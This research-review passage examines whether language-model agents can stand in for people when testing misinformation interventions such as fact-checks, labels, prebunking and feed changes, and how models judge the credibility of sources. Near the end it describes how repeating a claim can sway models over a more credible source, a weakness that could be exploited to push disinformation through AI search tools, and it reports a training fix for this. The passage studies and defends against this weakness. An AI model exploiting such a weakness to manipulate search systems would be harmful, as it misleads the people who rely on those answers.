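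Both studies used Reddit comments that the models may have seen in training, possibly along with the reactions to them. Pohl and colleagues argue that such exposure would make agents look more human, so it is unlikely to explain the failures they found but might explain the successes. A model would not have this advantage with a new rumour, which would not have been in its training data.

Researchers could use the paired design to test belief in rumours directly. They would record people's belief in a false claim before and after a fact-check, and have some people and agents read an irrelevant article instead. They would need new claims as well as famous hoaxes, because a model's training data may already include debunkings of the hoaxes.

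## Comparisons with experiments on exposure, corrections and other interventions

A health agency that simulates a rumour usually wants to know how much an intervention would help. A randomised experiment can measure this in people. Researchers randomly assign some participants to receive a fact-check, for example, and compare their beliefs with those of the other participants. The average difference is the treatment effect. To test whether a simulation would have predicted this effect, researchers can run the same experiment on agents and compare the results.

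A simulation can reproduce the effect of an intervention even when its agents' beliefs don match people's. If a fact-check lowers average belief in a claim from 0.6 to 0.5 among people and from 0.3 to 0.2 among agents, the simulated effect is right, but the agents are too sceptical both before and after the fact-check. A simulation can also get the effect wrong when its agents start with the same beliefs as people but react differently.

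### Repetition and populist framing

*Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* (Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of the illusory truth effect in GPT-3. The researchers recruited 1,000 people and simulated another 1,000 with the model. Each participant rated 32 short statements for truth, interest, importance or sentiment, then rated a second set of 32, half of which were repeated from the first. As a substitute for memory, the researchers began GPT-3's second prompt with a list of the simulated participant's earlier ratings.

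They described the effect of having seen a statement before with a straight line:

r′ = r + offset + tilt × (r − 3.5)

where r is the statement's average truth rating from participants who had not seen it, on a scale from 1 to 6, and r′ is the average from those who had. The offset was 0.26 in people and 0.54 in GPT-3. The tilt was −0.15 and −0.18, so repetition did most for statements that had seemed doubtful. A statement at 3.5 would rise to 3.76 among people and 4.04 in the simulation. One at 5 would hardly move among people and would rise to about 5.3 in the simulation.

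The confidence intervals for the two offsets overlap, so the difference in size may be due to chance. In both groups, repetition raised ratings of truth but not of interest, importance or sentiment, and it did not change truth ratings when participants had already judged the statement's truth the first time. A general tendency to score familiar text more highly would not produce this pattern. But the result does not hold for language models in general, since Bouleimen and colleagues later found a clear effect specific to truth in only one of four small models.

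GPT-3 reproduced the change in ratings but not the ratings themselves. It gave "Spiders have exactly six legs" a truth rating of 6.0, the highest possible, while people gave it 2.0.

In a second experiment, Griffin and colleagues used simulated participants to repeat a survey of 7,286 people in 15 countries. Each person had read a news article warning of falling purchasing power. One version was neutral, and the others blamed politicians, immigrants or both. People then rated how much they agreed with the article and how willing they were to act on it, for example by sharing it. The researchers gave the same articles to 2,153 simulated participants, each with invented demographics and a score for how deprived they felt.

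Of the 12 framing effects compared, three were statistically significant in both people and GPT-3, four in neither, two only in people and three only in GPT-3. GPT-3's results thus matched the human results on seven of the 12. But always predicting no significant effect would also have matched on seven, since that is how many of the human effects were not significant.

One of the matches is more impressive than a simple count shows, because the result was unexpected. In the human survey, blaming immigrants was expected to make the article more persuasive, but it made the article less persuasive, and the same happened with GPT-3. A model that had learned only the theory would have got this wrong, though GPT-3 may have learned the result itself, since the survey appeared in 2020. The simulated effects were also much too large. Blaming immigrants lowered agreement by 0.12 points on a seven-point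 scale among people and by 0.93 among simulated participants, and the other two shared effects were four to six times too large.

In the two effects found only in human participants, blaming politicians or immigrants did more to mobilise people who felt deprived than others. Simulated participants with high deprivation scores were more willing to act whichever article they read, but the framing did not affect them any more than it affected other simulated participants. An agency using this simulation to find the audience most at risk from populist rumours would therefore have failed to identify people who felt deprived.

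### Labels, accuracy prompts and prebunking

Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, studied credibility labels, one of the interventions that platforms use against misinformation. In the human experiment, 278 people rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10, and another 244 rated the same headlines with an AI-generated label such as "inaccurate", "unverified" or "accurate". The researchers gave three language models each participant's political affiliation and available demographics, along with the headline and any label, and asked for the participant's rating.

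The labels raised people's ratings slightly on average, and all three models reproduced the direction of the effect. The effect size (partial η², the share of the variation in ratings that the labels explain after the analysis accounts for political affiliation) was 0.003 in people, 0.002 with GPT-5.2, 0.001 with Gemma 2 9B and 0.168 with Llama 3.2 3B.

Part of Llama's excess could come from answers that are too uniform, because partial η² depends on how much ratings vary for other reasons. Suppose a label raises the average rating by 0.5 points. The label explains about 1.5% of the variation if ratings within each group have a standard deviation of 2, but 20% if the standard deviation is 0.5. The models ran at a temperature of 0, which removes one source of variation.

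The average over all labels is also a poor measure of a correction's effect, since a label that lowers belief in one headline can cancel out a label that raises belief in another. Hoq and Weninger therefore compared the change in ratings for 63 combinations of headline, label and political group. The models' changes correlated with people's at .86 for GPT-5.2, .85 for Gemma and .72 for Llama. These correlations are encouraging, although a model could achieve much of them just by raising its rating after an "accurate" label and lowering it after an "inaccurate" one.

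Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, tested accuracy prompts and a form of inoculation, or prebunking, which teaches people to recognise manipulation before they meet it. The researchers identified persuasion strategies in 214,646 fact-checked claims and wrote a briefing on how common each strategy is and which tend to occur together. The full briefing added a reminder that a persuasive style does not make a claim false.

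In the simulation, GPT-4o-mini played 50 personas built from real survey answers. Each persona rated 240 false claims and 40 true ones about events after the model's training data ended, on a scale from 1 to 7. In the human experiment, 749 American adults each received one briefing or none and rated 20 of the same claims. The outcome was discernment, here the average rating of true claims minus the average rating of false ones. The table shows how much three briefings changed it compared with no briefing:

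| Briefing | GPT-4o-mini | People |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy prompt | 0.00 | +0.12 |
| Reminder about persuasive style | +0.23 | −0.09 |
| Full briefing | +1.29 | +0.23 |

None of the human effects is statistically distinguishable from zero. The full briefing seemed to help people more with claims on unfamiliar topics (+0.42), but even this is a third of the simulated effect. Some of the gap comes from how far apart the ratings were. The full briefing increased how often a true claim ranked above a false one by about 13 percentage points for simulated participants and 4 for people, so by this measure the simulated effect was about three times the human effect, instead of nearly six times.

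The briefing lowered simulated participants' ratings of false claims and raised their ratings of true claims, by about 0.6 points each. People's ratings of false claims also fell, but their ratings of true claims stayed at 5.1 under every briefing. With another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, teaching the strategies without the reminder cut discernment from 0.88 to 0.44 because the simulated participants became suspicious of true claims. A researcher who had tested the briefings only on Gemini might have abandoned this one because of a side effect that did not occur in people.

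The accuracy prompt had little effect on people or GPT-4o-mini, but this match is weak evidence for the simulation's accuracy. Accuracy prompts aim to change what people share, and the participants here only rated how believable the claims were. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether agents would respond to an accuracy prompt as Pennycook and Rand describe.

The gap is larger for debunking. Nobody appears to have published a simulated replication of a debunking experiment, such as the warehouse-fire task, that uses the same comparison groups for agents as for people. The results for labels and prebunking do not fill this gap, because neither experiment measured the continued influence of a claim that participants had already absorbed. A proper replication would also have to account for memory, since an agent can usually still see the correction in its prompt.

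### A rewording that only the agents noticed

The most direct warning about using agents to screen interventions comes from a study of partisan news, *Can AI Debias the News?* (Feroz and Kunst, 2026). The study used ten opinion headlines from MSNBC, a liberal American news channel, that conservatives had rated as especially untrustworthy. OpenAI's o3-mini replaced emotive words with milder ones, so that an "attack" on the Civil Rights Act became a "criticism". Each of 176 Republicans then read a random mix of original and reworded headlines.

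The rewording had no effect on whether people trusted the headlines, thought they told the whole story or were open to the writer's view. The researchers created a simulated counterpart for every participant, with the same demographics, media trust and strength of political identity. The rewording had clear effects on these simulated readers with all six OpenAI models tested.

This may be because each simulated reader received all ten headlines in a single prompt, which makes small differences in tone easy to compare. When another group of conservatives saw the original and reworded versions side by side, they did rate the reworded ones as slightly less biased (59 versus 63 on a scale from 0 to 100). People who see one headline at a time may not notice or care about such a difference.

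In a second experiment, o3-mini changed the framing as well as the words, and this did raise conservatives' trust. The simulations mostly predicted the direction correctly but overestimated some effects. Three of the models also predicted that the new framing would put off liberal readers, which did not happen. All six predicted that it would work best on people with a strong political identity, but real participants showed no sign of this.

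An agency that tested both rewordings on language-model agents would have approved both, although only one worked, and would have targeted that one at the wrong readers.

### Seventy survey experiments

Each comparison so far has covered one or two experiments, and researchers may have chosen interventions that happen to be easy or hard for a language model to simulate. Larger collections reduce this problem. In *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (2026), Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues released GPT-4's predictions for 70 preregistered survey experiments with nationally representative American samples. The predicted and actual effects correlated at r = .81 across 156 contrasts, which are comparisons between two groups that the original researchers had hypothesized about.

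In *A Large-Scale Replication of Scenario-Based Experiments*, Cui, Li and Zhou (2025) repeated 156 experiments with simulated participants. According to Feroz and Kunst, the three models replicated 73% to 81% of the main effects and 46% to 63% of the interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another. But the simulated effects were generally too large. Hoq and Weninger report that the simulations also often produced significant effects where the original experiments had found none.

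A simulation's predictions can correlate highly with experimental results and still overstate the effects, because correlation doesn't depend on scale. For example, if three fact-checks reduce belief by 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20 standard deviations and a simulation predicts 0.15, 0.30 and 0.60, the correlation is perfect and the ranking is correct, but every prediction is three times too large. An agency could use the simulation to choose among the three fact-checks, but not to decide whether the best one is worth the money.

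### When predicting no effect passes the test

To check the size of an effect, researchers can use an equivalence test. An ordinary significance test looks for evidence that two quantities differ, and failing to find any may only mean that the data are poor. An equivalence test looks for evidence that they are close. The researcher first chooses a margin, δ, within which any difference is too small to matter. The simulation passes if the 90% confidence interval for its error, meaning the simulated effect minus the human effect, lies entirely between −δ and δ. This amounts to

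|E| + 1.645 × SE_E < δ

where E is the estimated error and SE_E is its standard error. When the human and simulated estimates are independent, SE_E is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors.

Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, point out that a forecast of no effect often passes too. Its error is simply the human effect with the sign reversed, and it has no uncertainty of its own. It therefore passes whenever

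|b| + 1.645 × SE < δ

where b is the human effect and SE its standard error. Researchers can work this out from the human experiment before they run a single agent.

Suppose a fact-check reduces belief by 0.08 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.04, and the margin is 0.20. For a prediction of zero, the left side is 0.08 + 1.645 × 0.04 = 0.146, so the prediction passes. The table compares it with three simulations, each of which has a standard error of 0.03:

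| Predicted reduction in belief | Left side of the test | Margin of 0.20 | Margin of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always zero | 0.146 | Pass | Fail |
| 0.08 (exactly right) | 0.082 | Pass | Pass |
| −0.02 (belief rises) | 0.182 | Pass | Fail |
| 0.24 (three times too large) | 0.242 | Fail | Fail |

With a margin of 0.20, a simulation in which the fact-check backfires slightly would pass, while one that gets the direction right but exaggerates the effect would fail. With a margin of 0.10, only the accurate simulation would pass.

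A narrower margin is not always possible, because even a perfect simulation cannot pass if the human experiment is too imprecise. The margin must be larger than 1.645 times the human standard error, or 0.066 in this example. In a simple experiment with two equal groups, a margin of δ requires more than about 2 × (1.645/δ)² people per group, which is about 136 for a margin of 0.20 and 540 for a margin of 0.10. Many misinformation experiments are too small for a margin of 0.10. In the prebunking experiment by Guo and colleagues, for instance, 145 people received the full briefing and 155 received none.

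Shao and colleagues applied the check to the 70 survey experiments. With a margin of 0.20 standard deviations, GPT-4's predictions passed on 58 of the 156 contrasts. Predicting no effect for every contrast would have passed on 72, including 42 of those 58, so GPT-4 did worse than that baseline by this measure.

The other 16 passes are better evidence, because a prediction of zero would have failed the test on those contrasts. A prediction of zero can fail just because the human estimate is imprecise, so one such pass proves little. But a simulation whose agents did not respond to the interventions at all, and whose predictions were as noisy as GPT-4's, would have averaged only 1.58 such passes. GPT-4's predictions therefore contain information about the interventions' effects, as the high correlation also suggests.

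The 42 passes should not all be counted as failures, because many interventions have small effects and a good simulation should predict small effects for them. Even a simulation that reproduced every human estimate, with GPT-4's level of noise added, would have had about half of its passes on contrasts where predicting zero also passes, compared with 72% for GPT-4.

Counting agreements on statistical significance has the same weakness. The human results were not significant for 93 (60%) of the archive's 156 contrasts, so always predicting no effect would have agreed with them on those 93. GPT-4 agreed on 91 or 110, depending on how the researchers calculated the uncertainty of its predictions. This weakness also made GPT-3's seven matches out of 12 on populist framing look better than they were.

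Shao and colleagues chose the margin for this archive themselves and added the analysis after seeing other results from their project, so the counts are exploratory. The argument doesn't depend on the exact counts, since anyone can repeat the calculation with another margin.

### Shrinking the predictions

If a simulation exaggerates every effect by a similar factor, researchers can correct it by multiplying its predictions by a constant. Shao and colleagues tried this with GPT-4. For each study, they estimated the constant from all the other studies, so that the study's own result did not affect the correction applied to it.

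Before rescaling, the average squared error of GPT-4's predictions was 10% lower than that of predicting zero every time. After rescaling, it was 66% lower. The number of passes at the 0.20 margin rose from 58 to 76. Predicting zero would also have passed on 54 of the 76, so the number of more informative passes, where predicting zero would have failed, rose only from 16 to 22. Rescaling moves predictions closer to zero, where many of the true effects are.

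An agency could do the same for fact-checks if it had a set of human experiments on similar fact-checks and had simulated them all with the same model. The exaggeration varies widely between models. Llama's response to credibility labels would need drastic shrinking, while GPT-5.2's would need almost none. Scaling by a constant also cannot correct an effect that points in the wrong direction or change the order in which a simulation ranks interventions. Feroz and Kunst could not have used it to predict which of their two rewordings would fail unless the simulated effect of the failed one had been much smaller.

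### Beliefs that should have moved further

Shao and colleagues also simulated two experiments on social norms, mainly with Claude Sonnet 5.5. In one, 4,003 Americans answered questions about climate change, and some of them then learned that 79% of Americans think people in the country should try to fight global warming, a figure many people underestimate. The other experiment gave 3,361 people in 11 countries a similar message about their own country. The simulated participants' personas contained the real respondents' earlier answers, including their guesses about what others think.

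The researchers had registered four comparisons of people's intentions to speak up about climate change, two on the average effect of the message and two on how that effect depended on the person's earlier guess. Sonnet passed the equivalence test on three of them, with a margin of 0.10. But a prediction of zero passed on all four, because the messages had hardly changed what people intended to do. In the American experiment, the human effect was 0.007 standard deviations. Two smaller models, from the Qwen and Gemma families, passed even though they predicted a slight effect in the wrong direction.

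The American message did change people's beliefs about the norm, raising them by 0.351 standard deviations, compared with 0.065 in the simulation. The other models that answered these questions also showed smaller effects than in people, between −0.075 and 0.197. Sonnet reproduced, however, the tendency for people who had underestimated support the most to change their beliefs the most, and the relationship was similarly strong (−0.162, compared with −0.182 in people).

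The comparison of average beliefs deserves some caution because the researchers chose to emphasise it after seeing the results. Sonnet recognised the American experiment every time the researchers asked about it, although it could not recall the 79% figure without help. But if it had remembered the findings, its agents' beliefs should have moved further than they did.

This is the opposite of the usual exaggeration, and it shows why researchers need to check the outcome that an intervention is meant to change. A correction might lower belief in a rumour without affecting whether people share it. A simulation whose agents ignored the correction would then match the human data on sharing, and a researcher who checked only sharing would conclude that the simulation was accurate.

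### Vaccination trials in Ghana and Sweden

Health agencies often care more about what people do than about the beliefs and intentions they report in surveys. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues, 2026) simulated two field experiments that used official records to check who was vaccinated against COVID-19. In Sweden, a payment of 200 kronor raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points in the part of the sample kept for testing, and four other interventions changed it by about two points or less. In rural Ghana, a small cash payment raised vaccination by 13.3 points and a larger one by 11.2. Vaccination was 3.2 points lower with a health message, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

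The researchers trained four open models on data from other vaccination experiments and surveys. The models then estimated the effect of the Swedish payment at 45, 20, 8 and −5 percentage points. Before this training, one of the models, OLMo 2 7B, had come fairly close to the Swedish results overall, but only because it predicted that about 2% of people would get vaccinated regardless of the intervention. GPT-4o estimated the payment's effect at 4.2 points, which matches the figure in the published paper, but the model may have seen that paper.

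Batistoni and colleagues next trained the open models on pilot data from a fifth of each trial's participants or villages. This brought the predicted vaccination rates close to the real ones. In Sweden, the typical error in the predicted treatment effects fell to between 2.3 and 3.0 points, compared with 2.3 for predicting that none of the five interventions had an effect. In Ghana, the models' errors ranged from 6.1 to 13.3 points, compared with 10.2 for predicting no effect. Some models that had received both kinds of training had errors below 10.2, but random variation in the human data is large enough to explain the difference.

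The models had mostly learned the pilot's results, including those due to chance. In the Swedish pilot, the payment happened to raise vaccination by only 1.6 percentage points, and the models trained on it predicted increases of between 1.6 and 2.8. Similarly, agents trained on a small human trial of a misinformation campaign may behave very much like the trial's participants but predict the campaign's effect no better than the trial itself does.

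### Adding news to a feed

All of these experiments gave a message to individuals. A platform can also intervene by changing what appears in people's feeds. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* tested several ways of getting users to engage with reliable news. The study used OASIS, the platform behind the simulated Twitter cascades, with 13,835 agents running on GPT-4o-mini. In each of 20 rounds, an agent received 40 real Twitter posts and could like, repost or comment on them or follow their authors. The researchers replaced some of the posts with news:

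| Change to the feed | News engagements per agent per round | Share of all engagements |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03 | 1.1% |
| Two news posts in random places | 0.23 | 7.6% |
| Two news posts in random places, under celebrities' names | 0.35 | 15.0% |
| Four news posts in random places | 0.36 | 12.0% |
| Two news posts in first and third place | 1.62 | 40.8% |

Moving news to the top (upranking) was by far the most effective change. An agency might conclude that it should negotiate better placement for its fact-checks before paying for more of them.

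The researchers checked part of the simulation against a 2024 field experiment on YouTube by Yu and others, in which people received more news in their recommendations. That experiment measured how many news videos people watched, while the simulation counted likes, comments, reposts and follows. The researchers treat both as signs of attention to news, although reposting takes less time than watching a video and, unlike private viewing, shows others what the user endorses.

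To compare the simulation with the YouTube field experiment, they divided the increase in news's share of engagement by the increase in its share of the feed. With two added posts in the simulation, news's share of the feed rose by 4.93 percentage points and its share of engagement by 6.55 points, a ratio of 1.33. With four added posts, the ratio was 1.11. For YouTube, they calculated a ratio of 16.29 / 11.99 = 1.36, and they concluded that the simulation and the field experiment agreed closely.

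The agreement depends on a figure that the researchers recalculated. Yu and others had reported that news's share of recommendations rose by about 8.73 points, which would give a ratio of 1.87. The new figure, 11.99, is a reasonable choice because it uses the same data and the same method of averaging as the effect on viewing. But the result changes too much with the method of averaging to be a precise benchmark.

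A ratio near 1 is also easy to obtain. If agents picked posts at random, news would gain the same share of their engagement as it gained of their feed, and the ratio would be 1. The simulation with four added posts, at 1.11, is closer to random clicking than to the people on YouTube. The comparison should therefore be reported with this baseline, just as the survey experiments should be reported with the baseline of predicting zero. Adding news did raise engagement with news in both settings, but random clicking would also have produced an increase.

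Upranking and celebrity names had no human benchmark, so the ranking of the interventions, which is the main purpose of the simulation, remains untested. One reason to doubt the upranking result is that agents engaged mostly with whatever was at the top of the feed. In the unmodified feed, the first three posts received 70% of all engagements. Agents engaged with 85% of the posts in first place but only 0.7% of those in eleventh place or lower, and whether the post in first place was news made little difference.

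People also pay more attention to the top of a feed, but they scroll and stop when something interests them, whereas the agents received all 40 posts in one prompt. Language models are known to treat text differently depending on its position in a long input. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest separating a post's rank in the feed from its place in the prompt. They could, for example, number the posts by rank and then shuffle them. If the post numbered first kept its advantage wherever it appeared in the prompt, the agents would be responding to rank. If the advantage instead went to whichever post appeared first, upranking would have come out ahead because of how the model processes long inputs.

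They also propose generating predictions with a simulation and then testing them in a human experiment. Here, the prediction would be that two news posts at the top of a feed attract more than four times as much engagement as four posts scattered through it. A trial with real users could compare just those two feeds, and its result could not have been known to the researchers or included in the model's training data beforehand.

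## How language models judge the credibility of sources and claims

When a rumour and a fact-check appear in the same feed, an agent's next stance depends largely on which one the language model treats as more believable. Suppose an agent simulates Marta, whose sister says that an onion keeps illness away, while a health news page says it doesn't. The model might rate the page as more credible because its training data showed the claim to be false, or because it generally gives news pages more weight than relatives. The real Marta might believe her sister because nobody in her sister's house has been ill all winter.

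Agents that judge credibility differently from people can distort a simulation. Agents that detect falsehoods too well will not pass on rumours that people would, which helps explain why simulated groups drift towards accurate answers. Agents that trust sources for different reasons than people may believe as many claims as people do, but different ones. A correction could then succeed in the simulation because agents trust its sender, even though real readers would ignore that sender.

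### Accuracy and fidelity

Researchers can compare a model's credibility judgements with expert ratings, with the conclusions a good reasoner would draw from the available evidence, or with what people believe. The first two comparisons measure accuracy, which matters for a fact-checking tool. A simulation needs fidelity, meaning that its agents believe what people would believe, even when people would be wrong.

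Suppose 100 people read the onion claim, which is false, and 40 believe it. In a simulation of the same people, 3 agents believe it with model A and 38 with model B. Model A judges the claim more accurately, since 97 of its agents are right, compared with 62 of model B's. But it simulates the group less accurately, because its number of believers is off by 37, while model B's is off by only 2. If further training stopped model A's last three believers from believing the claim, the simulation would become slightly worse.

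Good reasoning can also lead a person to disagree with experts. If four neighbours who seem unconnected all report that an onion remedy worked, a person who knows nothing else about flu has some reason to believe them.

### Agreement with expert ratings

In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) gave six models the homepage text of 2,286 English-language news sites and asked whether each site was reliable. The prompt did not define reliability. The researchers compared the answers with the ratings of NewsGuard, whose journalists had judged 1,188 of the sites reliable and 1,098 unreliable.

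The models correctly labelled between 85% and 97% of the unreliable sites. They did worse on the reliable ones. GPT-4o mini labelled 32% of those unreliable, and Llama 4 Maverick 35%. The same two models also labelled as unreliable 75% and 77% of the sites that another rating service, Media Bias/Fact Check, rates as medium credibility. Agents running on these models might treat a good deal of ordinary news as unreliable.

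Removing the homepage made little difference to the models' F1 scores, which are high only if a model finds most of the sites in a category and rarely puts other sites there. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.78 with only the web address and 0.86 with the homepage. GPT-4o mini scored 0.77 without the homepage and 0.79 with it. These scores are less impressive than they look if they refer to a single category, because putting every site in that category would score 0.65 or 0.68. But the small gap suggests that the models relied heavily on what they had already learned about each outlet, or on hints in its address.

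When a simulation uses real headlines with a famous outlet's name attached, the outlet's reputation may affect the agent even if the person the agent represents has never heard of the outlet. An invented outlet avoids this problem, but then the agent has none of the loyalties that real readers have to real outlets.

### Errors by political leaning

Among sites that NewsGuard considers reliable, the models misjudged right-leaning ones more often than centrist or left-leaning ones. This pattern held when Loru and colleagues repeatedly drew equal numbers of sites from every combination of political leaning and reliability, so it does not simply reflect how many sites of each kind were in the collection.

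They think a model may mistake legitimate right-leaning journalism for conspiracy content that uses similar words, because extremist rhetoric and misinformation often occur together in training data. They don't think the models have partisan preferences. The keywords the models gave for their verdicts offer some support for this explanation. Terms such as "deep state", "trump" and "biden" were common for unreliable sites, and "local news" was common for reliable ones. However, the keywords may not show what led to the verdicts, as with any explanation a model gives.

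AI search systems have a related imbalance. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) reports that right-leaning outlets made up 0.3% of news citations from OpenAI's models, 0.8% from Google's and 1.2% from Perplexity's, while left-leaning outlets made up 14.5%, 26.3% and 23.6%. This is weaker evidence of biased judgement, because the most-cited outlets were overwhelmingly of high quality and the imbalance could come from which articles the search turned up.

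A simulation with this bias could mislead researchers about who should deliver a correction. Because corrections work better when they fit the audience's worldview, a right-leaning newspaper may be a good choice for correcting a rumour popular among conservatives. If the agents distrust that newspaper, the simulation will underestimate how well its corrections work. Giving the agents conservative personas might remove or even reverse the bias, but Loru and colleagues tested the models without personas.

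### The same procedure for people and agents

Loru and colleagues also had 50 Italian adults with no training in credibility assessment follow the same procedure as a group of agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Participants chose five of six criteria and ranked them by importance. They then looked at a news site's homepage and up to two articles, scored the site on each criterion and decided whether it was reliable. Each person judged six sites. In the group of agents, one chose the criteria, others fetched the pages and scored them, and a last one gave the verdict. The comparison covers 27 Italian-language sites.

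People were about as likely to call a site reliable when NewsGuard considered it unreliable as when NewsGuard considered it reliable. The agents rejected every site that NewsGuard considered unreliable, but also many that it considered reliable. Of the sites that people considered reliable, the agents called 77% unreliable. The researchers also report strong agreement between agents and people on the sites that people considered unreliable, but this is poor evidence of shared judgement, since an agent that rejected every site would agree with people on all of those.

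The agents therefore judged credibility more like the experts than the participants did, which made them poor substitutes for the participants. A simulated Italian public built from these agents would distrust most of the news that the real participants trusted.

Both groups nearly always ranked factual accuracy first, but they also differed in their criteria. The agents consistently put ownership transparency (whether a site discloses its owner and funders) in their top three, while people rarely chose it and often ranked it last. People gave more weight to manipulative language and professional writing, and their rankings varied more. A well-written hoax on a site that hides its owner might therefore fool people more easily than agents. This fits the signs that models give too much weight to credibility when they judge ChangeMyView replies.

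However, both groups named their criteria before reading anything, and nobody tested whether the criteria determined the verdicts. Researchers could test this by adding an ownership statement to half the copies of a page and leaving everything else unchanged. The comparison also covered only one model and 27 sites from one country, which is too small a sample to show how much people and models differ in general.

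### Judgement or an imitation of it

Loru and colleagues conclude that models can reproduce the form of a human judgement without the process behind it. They suggest that models rely on associations between words, whereas people understand the content and apply standards to it. They use the term "epistemia" for the resulting illusion of knowledge, which arises when plausible text replaces verification. In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) divide human judgement into seven stages, compare each with a stage of text generation and argue that the two differ at every stage, for example in their grounding in the world and in causal reasoning.

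Cabitza and Colombo (2026), in *Beyond Epistemia*, accept the warning about fluent text but object to the comparison between humans and models. It gives the human a body, a social life and institutions to rely on, but leaves out the search tools, users and organisations that surround a model in practice. Part of the contrast therefore comes from how the comparison is set up. Cabitza and Colombo add that individual people also reason from correlations and misjudge how confident they should be. Human knowledge is often reliable because written records, replication and review catch such errors. Cabitza and Colombo think we should judge a model as part of the practice in which people use it. They compare it to a telescope, which astronomers learn from even though it doesn't perceive anything as an observer does.

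The experiment with the 50 Italians supports part of this objection. The participants matched NewsGuard's verdicts no better than they would have by guessing. Loru and colleagues attribute the participants' emphasis on accuracy to deliberate reasoning and the agents' to word associations, but they recorded the same kinds of data for both groups (criteria, scores and verdicts). The test with web addresses is better evidence that models judge without examining content, though people who recognise a newspaper's name may do the same.

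For a simulation to work, its agents' verdicts on credibility must change exactly when people's would, whether or not language models really judge. If a person would trust a health page less after it had been wrong twice, the agent simulating that person should too. Researchers can test this by changing one feature of a source at a time.

### Which source wins a disagreement

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested 13 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each prompt contained two tables that differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, about the same fictional person, building or other subject. The researchers attributed each table to an invented government agency, newspaper, private individual or social media account. Because the subjects and sources were fictional, the models could not have learned the right answer or any source's reputation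 in training.

The researchers measured how much the sources changed the probability that a model gave to answer A:

preference = P(A with sources) − P(A without sources)

Suppose one table gives 1987 as the year a bakery opened and another gives 1991. When no sources are given, the model assigns 1987 a probability of 0.55. If that probability rises to 0.75 when 1987 comes from a civil registry and 1991 from a social media user, the preference for the registry is 0.20. The researchers presented every pair of tables in both orders to cancel out any effect of their order.

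The models largely agreed in ranking government agencies first, newspapers second, and individuals and social media accounts last. Eleven of the 13 preferred both government agencies and newspapers to individuals and social media accounts. All 13 tended to side with newspapers with higher circulation and accounts with more followers. Gender, age and academic titles had only weak effects. Most models slightly favoured women, whereas in the human studies the researchers cite, people found men more credible.

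*Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) found a similar preference for authority. The same answer, right or wrong, influenced models far more when the prompt attributed it to human experts than to friends or other language models. When a human and another language model disagreed, models that changed their answer tended to follow the human if the prompt described that person as an expert, but the other model if the prompt described the person as a friend.

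These preferences lead the model to rank the health page above Marta's sister before her persona has any influence. That might suit a simulation of people who trust institutions, but Marta doesn't trust drug companies. Neither experiment shows whether saying so in her persona would be enough to override the model's default ranking.

Schuster and colleagues found that asking models which sources they trust can mislead researchers about which sources the models will side with. They asked models which of two sources was more credible and compared the answers with the models' choices between conflicting tables. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the stated preference was in the same direction as the choices and significantly stronger. In 38, or about a fifth, it was significant in the opposite direction. An agent might therefore give the expected answers in a survey on media trust but still side with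 the wrong source when two posts conflict.

### Repeated text outweighs the source

Schuster and colleagues then set a government agency against social media users and repeated the users' version in three ways. The table shows how far each way moved the models' average preference from where it stood without the repetition:

| How the users' version appeared | Shift in percentage points |
|---|---|
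| Two identical tables from two users | 33.9 |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 |
| One table that named both users | 6.2 |

All 13 models favoured social media whenever the table appeared twice, but they still favoured the government when it appeared once with two names on it. The number of copies therefore mattered much more than the number of people behind them. In a simulation, showing an agent the same post twice could have almost the same effect as showing it the same claim from two different people. Showing the post once, with a note that two friends had shared it, might have a far smaller effect. The way a simulation displays reposts could therefore determine whether agents believe a rumour or an official denial.

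Trusting a claim more because the same user repeated it is a mistake, since the second copy adds no evidence. Research that Schuster and colleagues cite found that the illusory truth effect can outweigh a source's credibility in people too. The direction of the models' bias may therefore be realistic, but its size can't be compared with the human effect because nobody gave people the same tables.

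The researchers treat the effect of repetition as a weakness, since anyone could exploit it to spread disinformation through AI search tools. Telling the models to consider the sources and disregard repetition helped but usually did not fully restore their original preferences. The researchers then trained Gemma 3 4B to give the same answers with and without repetition, and added a prompt about credibility. When a government agency's claim conflicted with an unattributed one, the effect of repetition fell from 45.9 to 9.6 points, and the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the agency. The retrained model should be a safer search assistant, but it might simulate human readers less accurately, because the training reduced a weakness that people share.

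### Recognising the better source without using it

Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested whether models use what they know about a source's track record. They gave 13 models 500 invented scenarios. In one, a trusted record shows which of two cabinets held a reference binder at 10:00, and two observers disagree about which cabinet held it at 12:00. According to the prompt, one observer was right in seven of eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. Another version swaps these histories and changes nothing else.

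In separate requests, the model has to identify the observer with the better history and choose the cabinet that the evidence supports. The researchers measured the effect of the swap on that choice:

effect = P(lower cabinet, second observer better) − P(lower cabinet, first observer better)

If a model chose the second observer's answer in 90% of the scenarios where that observer had the better history and in 20% of those where the first observer did, the effect would be 70 percentage points.

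With two cabinets to choose from, an observer who is right half the time provides no information, while one who is right seven times out of eight makes their answer seven times as likely as the alternative. A good reasoner with no other evidence would therefore always follow the better observer, and the effect would be 100 points. But the record from 10:00 is also evidence, and someone who thinks that binders rarely move could reasonably stick with the cabinet it lists. Zhang and colleagues therefore count neither answer as correct and measure only the change.

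These are the results for six of the models on the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios. The last column shows how much choices changed when the reports came from separate original observations instead of a single one:

| Model | Identified the better source | Effect of swapping histories (points) | Effect of independent evidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 0.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 26.9 |
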